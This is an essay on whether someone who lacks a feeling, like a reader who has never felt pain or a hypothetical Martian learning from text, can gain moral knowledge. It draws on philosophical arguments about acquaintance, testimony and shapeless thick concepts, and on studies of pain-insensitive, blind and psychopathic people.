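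Atiq then asks what would happen if the torturer could feel the victim's own pain. He takes suffering to consist of a pain and a felt aversion to it, so the torturer would feel the victim's aversion too. Because nothing in the feeling of an aversion marks it as somebody else's, the torturer would feel it as his own and want the pain to stop, at least to some degree. The nearest thing to a real case may be the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana, whose brains are connected. During one headache, Krista reported that her sister's head hurt, and then both of them howled. But after another accident, Krista said that she had felt her sister's pain and that it hadn't hurt her, and Atiq isn't sure what to conclude.

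Atiq accepts that nobody can feel another person's pain, so kind people are as ignorant of it as cruel people. But he thinks kind people do better because they feel distress at other people's suffering. Their distress is unpleasant and hard to bear, just as knowing the other person's pain would be. Someone who feels this distress and helps shows what Atiq calls intellectual courage. Someone who gets rid of it by changing the subject, or by taking a pill against empathy, is like a person who avoids the doctor for fear of bad news.

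The thought experiment is convincing, but partly because the torturer would be suffering himself, and hardly anyone doubts that people want their own suffering to stop. Atiq replies that a person in pain usually just wants *this* pain to stop, without thinking of it as hers, so her motive isn't selfish. Even so, the torturer could satisfy that desire by breaking the connection and leaving the victim in agony. Atiq has to appeal to intellectual courage to explain why he shouldn't, and the torturer might not care about intellectual courage either.

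Atiq allows that people can know truths about other people's pain without feeling it, perhaps including truths about its value. He also doesn't claim that indifferent people are missing a moral truth. He thinks they lack acquaintance, and that acquaintance matters because it would make them care. Agnes can get some of what he recommends from her books. If she puts one down because she can't bear to read on, and then picks it up again, she has the right sort of distress, although she has never had the pain that her distress stands in for.

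### Knowledge tied to a point of view

Faulkner gives the most thorough defence of the third premise. He first argues that none of the three accounts of Mary explains why she couldn't learn what red is like by being told. Suppose she is still in her room, watching a tomato on her monitor, and a man standing beside the tomato tells her it is a ripe red.

If seeing red would have given Mary a new concept, then she doesn't fully understand what the man looking at the tomato tells her. But the man with arthritis didn't fully understand what he was told either, and he still learned something. If seeing red would have given her new abilities, then she lacks the abilities the man's statement draws on. But someone who remembers the taste of Vegemite can report that it tastes yeasty, and people who have never tried it can know this on her word. Acquaintance seems a better explanation of what Mary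 lacks, because one person can't pass it on to another. Yet she could scan the man's brain while he looks at the tomato, point to the result, and correctly say that *this* is what it is like to see red. Faulkner concludes that she lacks the man's position as the one who is seeing. Knowledge of what an experience is like depends on grounds available only from the point of view of the person having it.

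To show that such knowledge can't pass from one person to another, Faulkner distinguishes two ways of learning from what people say. A hearer can treat a statement as evidence, as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles. She reasons that the speaker has usually been right, so he is probably right now. Faulkner calls the result knowledge got from testimony, and it rests on the hearer's own evidence. The hearer can instead trust the speaker, and then her belief rests on the speaker's grounds, even if she couldn't follow them. Faulkner calls only this second kind testimonial knowledge. Someone who believes a physicist that E = mc² can have testimonial knowledge of this without understanding the equation or the evidence.

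Faulkner thinks that a speaker can pass on knowledge by testimony only if he can state grounds that would, in principle, let the hearer know the thing at first hand, or can at least direct her to them. The physicist, or the scientific community behind her, can do this. So can a man who says that the cat is on the mat, although he can't put every detail of what he sees into words. Faulkner suggests that this loss of detail is why people like to see for themselves. A burn patient can't do it at all. To state his grounds for knowing what the pain is like, he has to describe them in terms that other people can use from their own point of view, and that description leaves out what made his knowledge the kind it was. Agnes can use his book as evidence for many true beliefs about pain, but she can't get from it his knowledge of how the pain feels.

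Faulkner extends this to morality through Hills's example of Ron, who spares Tamara because his rabbi says he should. Even if Ron acquired all the abilities Hills lists, he might still care only about doing what the rabbi says. Faulkner concludes that moral understanding must include being moved by the reasons one grasps. On this view, moral understanding is the whole outlook of a virtuous person, and moral knowledge depends on that outlook as knowledge of pain depends on the sufferer's. A speaker can state her reasons and may even get a hearer to follow her reasoning, but she can't make him share her motives by describing them.

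This makes Faulkner an unavailability pessimist, unlike Hopkins and Hills. He accepts that Eleanor can learn from a friend that eating meat is wrong, but he says she gains knowledge of a moral claim, not moral knowledge. He says Hopkins and Hills concede too much because they overlook this difference.

One weakness is the condition on testimonial knowledge. If it lets a speaker direct the hearer to his grounds instead of stating them, the man beside the tomato can satisfy it by telling Mary to come out and look. Faulkner could reply that Mary would then see the tomato from her own point of view and not from the man's, but someone who walks over to look at the cat also sees it from their own point of view and not from the speaker's.

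A more serious problem is that Faulkner identifies these kinds of knowledge by their grounds, so of course nobody can have them on other grounds. The colour-blind man doesn't know *by sight* that his tie is green, but he does know it. Likewise, Agnes can't know about pain in the sufferer's way, but that doesn't show that there is any truth about pain, or about right and wrong, that she can't know. Faulkner's third premise may be correct, but it doesn't make any moral claim unknowable to a reader.

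Extending the argument to morality also changes what it is about. Mary can gain the point of view she needs by glancing at a tomato, whereas a virtuous outlook takes years of upbringing. Faulkner himself stresses this difference and illustrates it with Richard Moran's work on *Macbeth*. Readers easily imagine that Banquo comes back as a ghost, but they resist imagining that Duncan's murder was unfortunate only because Macbeth slept badly, since they would have to take up an outlook they find repellent. The burned torturer shows that feeling pain doesn't give a person the virtuous outlook, and Agnes may have that outlook without ever having felt pain.

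So "what she learns" changes meaning during the argument. A first pain teaches someone how pain feels, whereas the knowledge Faulkner calls moral requires being moved by the right reasons. Kahane's claim could connect the two, because on his view the way pain feels is itself the reason not to inflict it. But that supports a much narrower conclusion than the original one. A creature that has never felt anything bad could know from books that hurting people is wrong, and could often tell which acts hurt them, but it wouldn't fully grasp why. Agnes would lack much less of that understanding, if any.

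### Grades of knowing what it is like

Faulkner thinks it is worthwhile for people to try to tell each other how things feel. Speakers want a listener to imagine being in their position as well as believe them, and if she succeeds, she can come to know what they know. Mary fails because she has no memories of colour to imagine with, but most listeners have some relevant memories.

*Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (Cath 2018) starts from the same conflict. People say that nobody knows what war is like without having been in one, yet they buy Karl Marlantes's *What It Is Like To Go To War*, which he wrote partly for politicians who have never fought. The Australian journalist Stan Grant likewise set out to tell non-Indigenous readers how racist abuse feels to Indigenous people. Cath's later book, *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024), traces the conflict to two plausible conditions. To know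 what something is like, a person must have experienced it, and she must know an answer to the question "What is it like?" People can usually pass on answers to questions, but not experiences.

Cath resolves the conflict by distinguishing three grades of knowledge. A veteran has the gold standard, because his idea of how war feels comes from his own experience of it. Someone who has only learned true statements about how war feels has the bronze standard. Cath illustrates the silver standard, which lies between them, with an ambulance officer who has never been to war but has dealt for years with badly injured, terrified and sometimes violent people. When she reads the veterans' accounts, she learns which of her own experiences resemble theirs, and she can then think of war as feeling partly like *that*.

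The idea comes from Kendall Walton's work on empathy. Emily imagines exploring a cave, as her friend Oscar is doing at that moment, and begins to panic. She empathises with Oscar if she uses her own panic as a sample and thinks that he feels like *this*, but not if she merely concludes that he is panicking too.

Silver-standard knowledge is better the more closely the reader's own experience resembles the one she reads about. People can also differ in how many truths they know. For example, if two researchers have never fought, and one has studied only the guilt and shame that soldiers feel while the other has also studied their comradeship and elation, the second knows more about what war is like.

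Martin does fairly well by this standard, because Joan can tell him which of his own disappointments to draw on. Agnes knows some parts of the experience of a burn better than others. She has only the bronze standard for the searing sensation, but she can reach the silver standard for the exhaustion, the dread of the next morning's dressing and the desire for it all to stop, because she has experienced these in other settings.

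Faulkner disagrees with Cath about the grades. He denies that the bronze standard is knowledge of what an experience is like, and he thinks that imagination, where it works, gives the same knowledge as the experience itself. The dispute about bronze is mostly over words, since both accept that Agnes can know many truths about pain from reading. Cath seems closer to the truth about imagination. The ambulance officer is probably right about the fear and wrong about the boredom, so it would be odd to say that she either knows what war is like or doesn't. She may also be unable to tell how good her sample is. Martin could suppose that betrayal feels like an ordinary let-down, only worse, and he would have no experience of his own to show him the mistake.

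The middle grade may often be enough for moral purposes. L. A. Paul argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by considering what it would be like, because without the experience they can't assess its value even roughly. Cath replies that different experiences have a good deal in common, so someone who has looked after younger siblings may be able to assess some of that value in advance. The same should hold for harms. A hospital manager deciding whether to pay for a slower, gentler way of changing dressings needs to know roughly how bad the pain is, but not exactly how it feels. If Agnes had the job, she could compare what patients say about the dressings with what they say about nausea, which she has felt.

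### Describing a feeling and arousing one

Some writing makes readers feel something rather than only describing feelings. Frazer (2017) notes in *Moral Sentimentalism*, a guide for political theorists, that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* carefully analyses how speakers stir emotion but stirs very little in its readers. Hume complained that a philosopher who considers characters in the abstract, alone in his study, hardly feels the difference between virtue and vice, whereas a historian does. Adam Smith advised writers who want to move people to report what happened and how it affected those involved and those who watched, and to leave out their own exclamations.

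A hospital chart might record that a patient rated the pain of a dressing change at nine out of ten, which gives a reader bronze-standard knowledge. The patient's memoir might describe how he learned to recognise the squeak of the dressing trolley and would start to sweat when it was still two rooms away. This gives the reader more facts, but it may also make her stomach tighten, and she can then draw on her own feeling of dread when she thinks about his experience.

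However, readers often feel something different from what the victim felt. Joan's letter makes Martin angry on her behalf, but he doesn't feel betrayed. Someone who pities the victim while reading the memoir doesn't learn from her pity how a burn feels, because pity isn't a sample of pain, though her pity may still matter morally. Hutton's Wilma changed her mind because of a novel, but it didn't teach her what it was like to be a slave. Writing that arouses feeling may be better at making readers care, or at changing their verdicts, than at acquainting them with the harm.

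A strong reaction also doesn't show that the account is accurate. Hume was at first reluctant to stir his readers' feelings, which he compared to bribing them, and Jeremy Bentham thought that writers who did so were dodging the duty to give reasons. Frazer answers that a writer can mislead people just as well with bad arguments. He recommends telling the story from several sides, the police officer's as well as the suspect's. But he admits that the only way to check whether a made-up character's feelings are realistic is to ask whether they seem plausible. A reader who has felt something similar can judge that, whereas Agnes would have to rely on other readers to tell her if an invented burn victim's feelings seemed unrealistic.

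Writing can sometimes help people imagine an experience they have never had. Earl Conee describes Martha, who has never seen cherry red but is very good at visualising shades that lie between others. Someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she has seen, and she can now picture it. Conee meant this as an objection to accounts like Lewis's, since Martha is able to imagine cherry red but doesn't know what it is like until she does so. But the example also shows that a short description can help a reader imagine a missing experience if they have had experiences on either side of it. Similarly, Matthew Soteriou can imagine a friend playing Beethoven's Fifth on the harmonica, though he has never heard it, because he remembers the friend, the tune and the sound of a harmonica.

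Mary has never seen a colour close to red. Agnes has never felt anything close to the searing sensation, although she has felt plenty that is close to the misery that goes with it. The Martian has never felt anything bad, so it has no experience close to either. For a reader like the Martian, the memoir differs from the chart only in how much information it contains. The Martian would learn about the trolley, the sweating and the two rooms from the memoir, and it could learn from the reviews that people cried at that page. With enough books and reviews, it could probably predict which passages would make people cry, and it might even learn to write such passages.

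## Whether an outsider can learn the pattern of moral judgements from text

The Martian might give up on knowing how pain feels and try only to use words such as "cruel" and "kind" as people do, including for acts that none of its books mentions. Philosophers would call it an outsider, someone who learns people's words without sharing their feelings and concerns. Agnes and Martin have each missed an experience, but they aren't outsiders in this sense, because they get angry about much the same things as their neighbours.

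Thick words, such as "cruel" and "betrayed", both describe and evaluate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts "selfish" with "bad". Someone who calls an act bad barely describes it, whereas an act can be selfish only if the person put herself ahead of others to some degree. So a thick word gives an outsider some information about which acts it applies to, though perhaps not enough to learn the pattern.

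### What a kind person knows

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argues that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and that nobody could write down what she knows as a set of rules. Suppose someone tries, starting with "Don't upset people." This rule fails when sparing one person's feelings would violate another's rights, so he adds an exception for rights. Then he needs a rule for rights too trivial to insist on. McDowell thinks that however subtle the code becomes, there will be cases where applying it mechanically would strike its author as wrong, even though he hasn't changed his mind about kindness.

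People resist this because they assume that anyone who judges consistently must be following some rule, even if she can't state it. McDowell argues against this assumption with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes the series correctly up to 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both the rule his teacher meant and a strange one that gives 1004 next. McDowell concludes that teachers' confidence in their pupils can't come from having detected a rule in the pupils' minds, because the evidence always fits more than one. He doesn't suggest that teachers should worry about this.

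### Whether cruel acts have anything in common

McDowell applied similar ideas to outsiders in a 1981 paper, "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". As Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, reconstructs it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Two acts can't differ in whether they are cruel unless they also differ in some way that people can describe without evaluating the acts.
2. It doesn't follow that all cruel acts share some feature, describable in this way, that other acts lack.
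3. If they share no such feature, an outsider who attends only to non-evaluative descriptions can't work out from past cases which new acts are cruel.
4. So an outsider may be unable to apply "cruel" correctly to new cases unless he engages with the evaluations that people use it to make.

Philosophers call a word shapeless if the things it applies to have nothing in common that anyone could state without evaluating them. Väyrynen (2014), in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes two illustrations. Margaret Little points out that it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or forget to invite someone to a party, but that a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap isn't being cruel. Simon Kirchin imagines a young child who desperately wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk, and even then sharing may be kinder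 if somebody has just hurt her feelings.

McDowell claims only that moral words *may* be shapeless, and showing that they are is harder. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for this in the literature, and Roberts agrees that there is no decisive argument on either side. Supporters usually say that an outsider could not plausibly imitate the way insiders use a word like "cruel", and that shapelessness would explain why. But this assumes that an outsider would fail, which is what is in doubt. Roberts describes another possible explanation, that cruel acts share a non-evaluative pattern so hard to detect that an outsider is very unlikely to find it. If so, reading more might help an outsider find the pattern.

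R. M. Hare thought that a thick word such as "tactful" combines a description with an evaluation, so that a tactful act has certain non-evaluative features and is good because of them. An outsider could then learn the description and pick out the tactful acts without approving of them. Roberts's examples suggest that this is harder than Hare's view implies. Interrupting a speaker is usually impolite, but it can be tactful if it saves him from a blunder. An outsider may know that tact generally has something to do with concern for other people's feelings and still not know which interruptions are tactful.

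Väyrynen doubts that the difficulty of defining words like "cruel" in independent terms has much to do with values. Philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red" that way. Biologists also classify some bodily structures by their role in development, which can stay the same when the underlying genes change. People learn "horse" from examples, whatever they feel about horses, so if "cruel" is hard to define only in the way that "horse" is, this gives no reason to think that learning it takes a special feeling.

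He also argues that many evaluative words have a shape within a particular context. Once we settle how far a person may favour herself, "selfish" applies to anyone who goes further, and an outsider can understand that threshold without disapproving of anyone. This helps the outsider less than it seems to, because he still has to learn where the threshold lies in a marriage, a business deal or a famine, and he would probably need a great many examples to do so.

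### The argument from finite learning

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson (who devised the Mary thought experiment), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern to learn. They stress how closely moral judgements follow descriptions. For example, a woman hears that a man broke a promise and thinks he did wrong. She changes her mind when she learns that he had to break it to save a life, and changes it back when she learns that many more people died as a result.

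Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument. People learn a word from a finite number of examples and, given enough of them, can usually tell whether it applies to a new case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that people have recognised something the cases have in common, even if it is enormously complex. If the cases had nothing in common, it would be incredible that people applied the word so consistently.

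Wittgenstein thought that games have no common feature, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that what games have in common may be an either-or. Perhaps every game involves competition, or taking turns, or make-believe. But anyone can construct a trivial either-or by listing all the cases. "Kicking this dog, or teasing that boy, or..." would eventually cover every cruel act, but it wouldn't help anyone judge an act that isn't yet on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), particularists and generalists generally agree that such lists don't count as moral principles, partly because they explain nothing. A pattern that people can learn has to be much more compact than the list of cases.

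Jay Garfield objects that people's limited minds could learn a pattern in moral judgements only if it were short and clear, and that somebody should then have been able to state it. But people evidently can learn complicated patterns that they can't state. The grammar of a language is neither short nor clear, yet the fluent speaker in Driver's example can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to name the rule.

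Tsu's other objections come from research on concepts and reasoning. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. This suggests that they learn "bird" from features of typical birds rather than from a feature all birds share. John Horty thinks that people who understand a word know generalisations with exceptions. They infer that Tweety flies when told that Tweety is a bird, and withdraw the inference when told that Tweety is a penguin. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known opponent of moral principles, had already argued in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that people can learn moral concepts from instances that lack the kind of similarity that would support general principles.

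If people learn "cruel" from typical cases, or by learning generalisations with their exceptions, Jackson, Pettit and Smith are wrong to insist that all cruel acts have a feature in common. But an outsider such as the Martian could learn in either way too, so these objections do little to show that it would fail.

### Whether learners need to share the responses

McDowell explains learners' success differently. Somebody tells or shows a pupil what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, and the pupil goes on to new instances by himself. McDowell thinks this would be even more puzzling if the pupil had to guess a universal formula from so little teaching. He finds it less puzzling if pupil and teacher share a human nature and a way of life, because a few examples can then refine the pupil's sense of which situations are alike. He quotes Stanley Cavell, who says that people go on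 in the same way because they share interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness.

Tsu gives the example of an elderly man in China who dresses in colourful costumes and dances for his parents. People there may see this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why people call them pious.

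The foreigner would do better if he also read about them. He might find stories in which the parents laugh and feel young again, and neighbours who praise the son for not minding how silly he looks. McDowell's outsider has only non-evaluative descriptions of past cases, but a reader also gets people's reactions, their reasons and the other moral words they use. Even if cruel acts have nothing in common except the response they provoke, people often write about their responses, so the Martian can try to learn what provokes this one. Shared responses may explain why children need so few examples of cruelty, but they don't show that an outsider couldn't learn the pattern from vastly more.

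McDowell could answer that the Martian is in the same position as Wittgenstein's pupil. Even ten thousand examples fit more than one way of continuing the pattern. Human learners never consider most of the strange ways, because these group together cases that don't seem similar to them. The Martian may find different things similar, and could use "cruel" correctly for years before applying it in a way that baffles everyone. This is a serious worry, but it mainly concerns cases unlike any the Martian has read about, and arguments alone can't show how often it would misjudge those.

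### A definition of betrayal and a stock of stories

Moral judgements may follow a pattern that is too complex for anyone to put into words, and Väyrynen points out that a word whose use follows such a pattern would not be shapeless. Tsu, however, infers that there is no pattern from the claim that nobody can write down a rule, on the ground that if right acts had a natural feature in common, people could turn it into a principle.

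Suppose the Martian starts with a definition: to betray someone is to break a promise to them or to repeat what they said in confidence. This fits what Joan's colleague did, but it gets at least three other cases wrong:

- A man promises to have lunch with a friend and doesn't turn up, because he has stopped to help at a road accident. He broke a promise, but hardly anyone would say that he betrayed his friend.
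- A woman tells an ambulance crew which pills her unconscious brother has taken, although he told her in confidence. She repeated a secret, but she didn't betray him.
- A manager blames Joan for a mistake made by her closest friend at work, and the friend sits there and says nothing. The friend has broken no promise and repeated no secret, but Joan could reasonably feel betrayed.

Adding "without a good reason" to the definition handles the lunch and the pills, but then the Martian has to know which reasons are good. Adding "or to let down someone who was counting on you" covers the silent friend, but it also covers a referee who awards a penalty against his brother's team when his brother was counting on him not to. The obvious repair is to require that the person was entitled to count on you, but "entitled" is another evaluative word. McDowell would expect the repairs to keep relying on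 evaluative words.

Now suppose the Martian has no definition of betrayal but has ten thousand short stories that people have labelled as cases of betrayal or not. Some characters miss lunch because of an accident, some because of a hangover and some because they got a better offer. Others repeat secrets to doctors, to journalists, to their wives, or to people who already knew. From these stories the Martian could learn that a danger to someone's life usually excuses repeating a secret and that wanting to seem interesting doesn't. It could also learn how such facts combine, for example that a remark's being funny is a reason to make it at a party but a reason not to make it at a funeral. The Martian could judge a new story by its resemblance to many old ones, without producing a usable definition. For stories fairly like those it has read, it would then have part of what Hills calls understanding,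 the ability to judge similar cases.

The Martian would also learn the labellers' mistakes. Väyrynen notes that people who fully understand a word can still be wrong about what it applies to. If the labellers forgive unfaithful husbands more readily than unfaithful wives, the Martian will learn their double standard.

### What would count as evidence

Testing the Martian on a kind of case that its stories leave out would be more informative than testing it on similar ones. After reading about forty missed lunches, it might get the forty-first right just by looking for the word "accident", so a high score on such stories would prove little. Suppose the stories are all about friends, relatives and colleagues. The new case could be about a court interpreter who leaves out part of a refugee's testimony because it would embarrass the interpreter's own government. Many people would call this a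 betrayal, even though the refugee barely knows the interpreter and told him no secret.

Another good test is to change one fact at a time, as in the example of the broken promise, and check whether the Martian changes its verdict when people change theirs. Kirchin's example of refusing a child chocolate would also work well, because a learner that had only come to associate refusing a child with cruelty would give the same answer in every version.

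If the Martian agreed with people on such cases about as often as they agree with each other, that would be strong evidence that an outsider can learn the pattern from text. A defender of McDowell might reply that the Martian had by then become an insider, but it would have become one by reading, without having the feelings. Its success wouldn't show that cruel acts share a non-evaluative feature, since it might have relied on reported reactions and other moral words. To test for such a feature, someone would have to remove those reactions and words from the stories, leaving only descriptions of what people did.

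McDowell's side would gain support if the Martian did well on familiar kinds of case but badly on unfamiliar ones, however many stories it read, while human beings did well on both after reading only a few. Mistakes that no person would make, like the pupil's 1004, would be especially strong evidence. But failure is harder to interpret than success, because a pattern may exist that the learner was too weak to find. Tests on text-trained models, the nearest real equivalent of the Martian, could therefore more easily show that an outsider can learn to apply moral words than that no outsider can.

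## What people who lack a feeling know about it

Agnes has real counterparts. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare disorder of the nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals, have to learn about pain mainly from other people's words and reactions. People born blind have to learn about colour in much the same way, and people with strong psychopathic traits grow up hearing about guilt and sympathy while feeling little of either. Researchers can therefore compare what these people know with what everyone else knows.

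### People who have never felt pain

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested whether patients with this condition can judge other people's pain. According to *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post about the study, none of the twelve patients grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them or touched them with something at 50 degrees Celsius.

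The patients and a larger comparison group used a scale from 1 to 10 to rate the pain in verbal descriptions of events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite. They also rated the pain in video clips of accidents, such as a boxer badly straining his ankle or a woman falling forward on a treadmill. The clips didn't show the victims' faces, and nobody in them cried out. Participants also judged pain from facial expressions in a separate test and filled in a questionnaire about how readily they share other people's emotions.

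The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the comparison group's for the verbal descriptions. They were also about as likely to see pain in a face. But they gave the accident clips lower and more varied ratings, and found them less upsetting to watch.

The patients had learned how painful a drilled tooth is, but they tended to underestimate pain when they saw only the accident. One explanation is that people often talk about dentists but rarely about falling on treadmills. Another is that the patients had probably fallen many times without pain, which could have misled them about what other people feel. In either case, Agnes would judge pain well from the burn patients' books, or from a patient's groans as the nurse pulls at the dressing, but she might do worse with a patient who lies silent.

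Empathy seems to have made up for some of this. Patients with higher empathy scores gave higher pain ratings to both the faces and the clips, a relationship that didn't appear in the comparison group. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer conclude that people don't need a normal experience of pain to perceive it in others and feel for them, though people without that experience may greatly underestimate others' pain if they aren't very empathetic. This fits Atiq's suggestion that distress at someone's suffering can partly stand in for acquaintance with it. With only twelve patients, though, one or two unusual people can change the correlation a lot. The ratings also can't show whether the patients knew what pain is like, since someone who met only Cath's bronze standard could still give drilling a nine.

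Danziger later scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen other people while they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. According to a popular theory, people understand someone else's pain by simulating it with their own pain circuits. Danziger's team therefore expected the patients to show less activity in the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, according to the summary quoted in *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). These areas respond both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. But Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*, reports that they responded in the patients too. The researchers suggested that this activity reflects how upsetting the scene is rather than a simulation of the pain. Both areas also respond to grief and social exclusion, so the patients may have drawn on those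 experiences instead.

However, more activity in these areas went with more bodily arousal only in the comparison group. Among the patients, but not the comparison group, higher empathy scores went with more activity in areas that people use to take someone else's perspective. The patients may have had to reason their way to a response that other people have automatically. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* also raises the possibilities that the shared areas respond to anything important, not specifically to pain, and that a brain that has never received pain signals develops differently. The scans therefore count against the theory that people can respond to another's pain only by using their own pain circuits, but they don't show that the patients' responses felt like anyone else's.

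### What blind people know about colour and animals

A patient who has never felt pain can still compare it with grief or nausea, but someone blind from birth has nothing comparable for colour, since no sound or texture is much like yellow. Blind people still know a good deal about colour, and many know, for example, that orange is more like red than like blue. John Locke underestimated this knowledge. He thought that a blind man might learn that marigolds are yellow and suppose that "yellow" meant their texture.

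Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, studied how blind people learn what animals look like. They tested twenty adults who had been blind from birth and twenty sighted adults of similar age and education, along with thirty-five sighted people online. In one task, participants sorted thirty animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers compared the two groups' piles and measured how briefly and consistently sighted people described their own.

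| What participants sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups (1 = perfect agreement) | How easily sighted people put it into words (higher = more easily) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour when asked what animals look like, which suggests they had not learned this mainly by remembering descriptions. If they had, they should have done best on colour, because "white" describes a polar bear's colour far better than any phrase describes its shape.

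The blind participants' mistakes suggest that they inferred an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur and 30 percent said that elephants do, as one might expect of mammals, while nearly all the sighted participants said that both have bare skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65 percent of the sighted group chose the parrot, but 63 percent of the blind group chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference can also be more accurate than sight. Most of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while most of the sighted ones said that they have skin, probably because the scales are too fine to see easily.

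Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people learn about appearance from language mostly indirectly, by learning what kind of thing an animal is and how kinds relate to looks. However, their argument assumes that sighted people mention animals' colours, which are easy to describe. They concede that people may talk about animals' colours less than about their shapes, though they know of no evidence for this. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in a reply titled *Sighted people's language is not helpful...*, argue that the problem is what sighted people say. If they are right, the blind participants may have remembered descriptions well but come across too few of them.

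The same thing could happen with harm. The burn patient tells his readers about the dressing trolley because they have never heard one coming. He may not mention that severe pain makes it hard to follow a conversation, since he assumes everyone knows. Agnes would then miss some ordinary facts about pain that anyone could have told her.

In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues studied what blind people understand about colour. Half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with all of the sighted ones. But the National Eye Institute (2021) reports that the blind participants understood, as well as anyone, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Blind and sighted people also agree that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars. The researchers then described invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and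 asked how likely another one was to be the same colour. Since the objects were invented, nobody could have told the participants the answers in advance. The Brighter Side's *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* reports that blind and sighted people gave identical judgements.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected a fairy tale book to have more colours than an instruction manual, and one blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. The blind participants' estimates closely followed other people's ratings of how useful it was for each object to be colourful (correlation 0.82). GPT-4, an older text-only model, showed the same overall pattern, although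 it agreed with people less than they agreed with each other and its estimate for scrapbooking tape was far off.

These participants had no acquaintance with colour, yet they could give reasons and apply them to new cases, which is something like what Hills calls understanding. But blind people don't always use what they know about colour. In an earlier study described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Martin could likewise fail to use what he learned from Joan's letter.

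A blind person can know the whole explanation of why bananas are yellow, because it doesn't include how yellow looks. If Kahane is right, the explanation of why pain is bad does include how pain feels, which also limits the comparison between the two cases.

### Psychopathy and moral judgement

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. People with strong psychopathic traits resemble Hutton's Barney, who watches *Roots* and feels nothing. If moral verdicts depend on feeling for victims, these people should get many verdicts wrong.

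For a long time the main evidence that people who lack empathy also fail to understand something about morality came from a test devised for children. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that even three-year-olds agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but say that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. Psychologists call the first kind of wrong conventional and the second moral. In 1995 James Blair gave the test to patients in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder", and reported that they had trouble telling the two apart. He thought that because they didn't empathise with victims, they didn't see suffering as a reason that holds no matter who is in charge.

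But the patients tended to say that talking in class, like hitting, is wrong even with the teacher's permission. This mistake is surprising, because one might expect people who don't see why hitting is worse to say that permission makes both fine. The patients could have been confused, but a patient who hopes to be released also has a good reason to condemn everything.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, repeated the test with 109 prisoners, using a forced-choice format meant to discourage such strategic answers. Total psychopathy scores did not predict the prisoners' performance, but IQ and some narrower traits within psychopathy did. The researchers concluded only that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong, which seems right, given that some narrower traits mattered.

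Later work with other tests found similar results. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Others measured how people reason about moral problems, for instance whether they appeal to general principles or to self-interest. The correlation with psychopathy was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the reasoning tests, though the second was not statistically significant. The combined correlation was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in people's answers. Even this may be too high, because the correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones.

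The dilemmas are also a doubtful test of moral knowledge. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person as the atypical answer, but many philosophers defend it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a method that separately measures a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and general preference for doing nothing. In studies using this method, people with stronger psychopathic traits were consistently less sensitive to moral norms and, in some samples, also less sensitive to consequences. Someone who cares less about the rule against killing can therefore look like a committed utilitarian in the usual dilemmas.

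Marshall and colleagues think the simplest explanation for these results, though not the only one, is that psychopathic people know what is wrong but don't much care. They also found that people with stronger psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm when asked which considerations matter to their moral judgements (a correlation of −0.26). *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that such traits affected what people said they would do, but not what they judged to be right. If this explanation is right, the main thing these people lack, of the four a feeling may supply, is the tendency to care and act.

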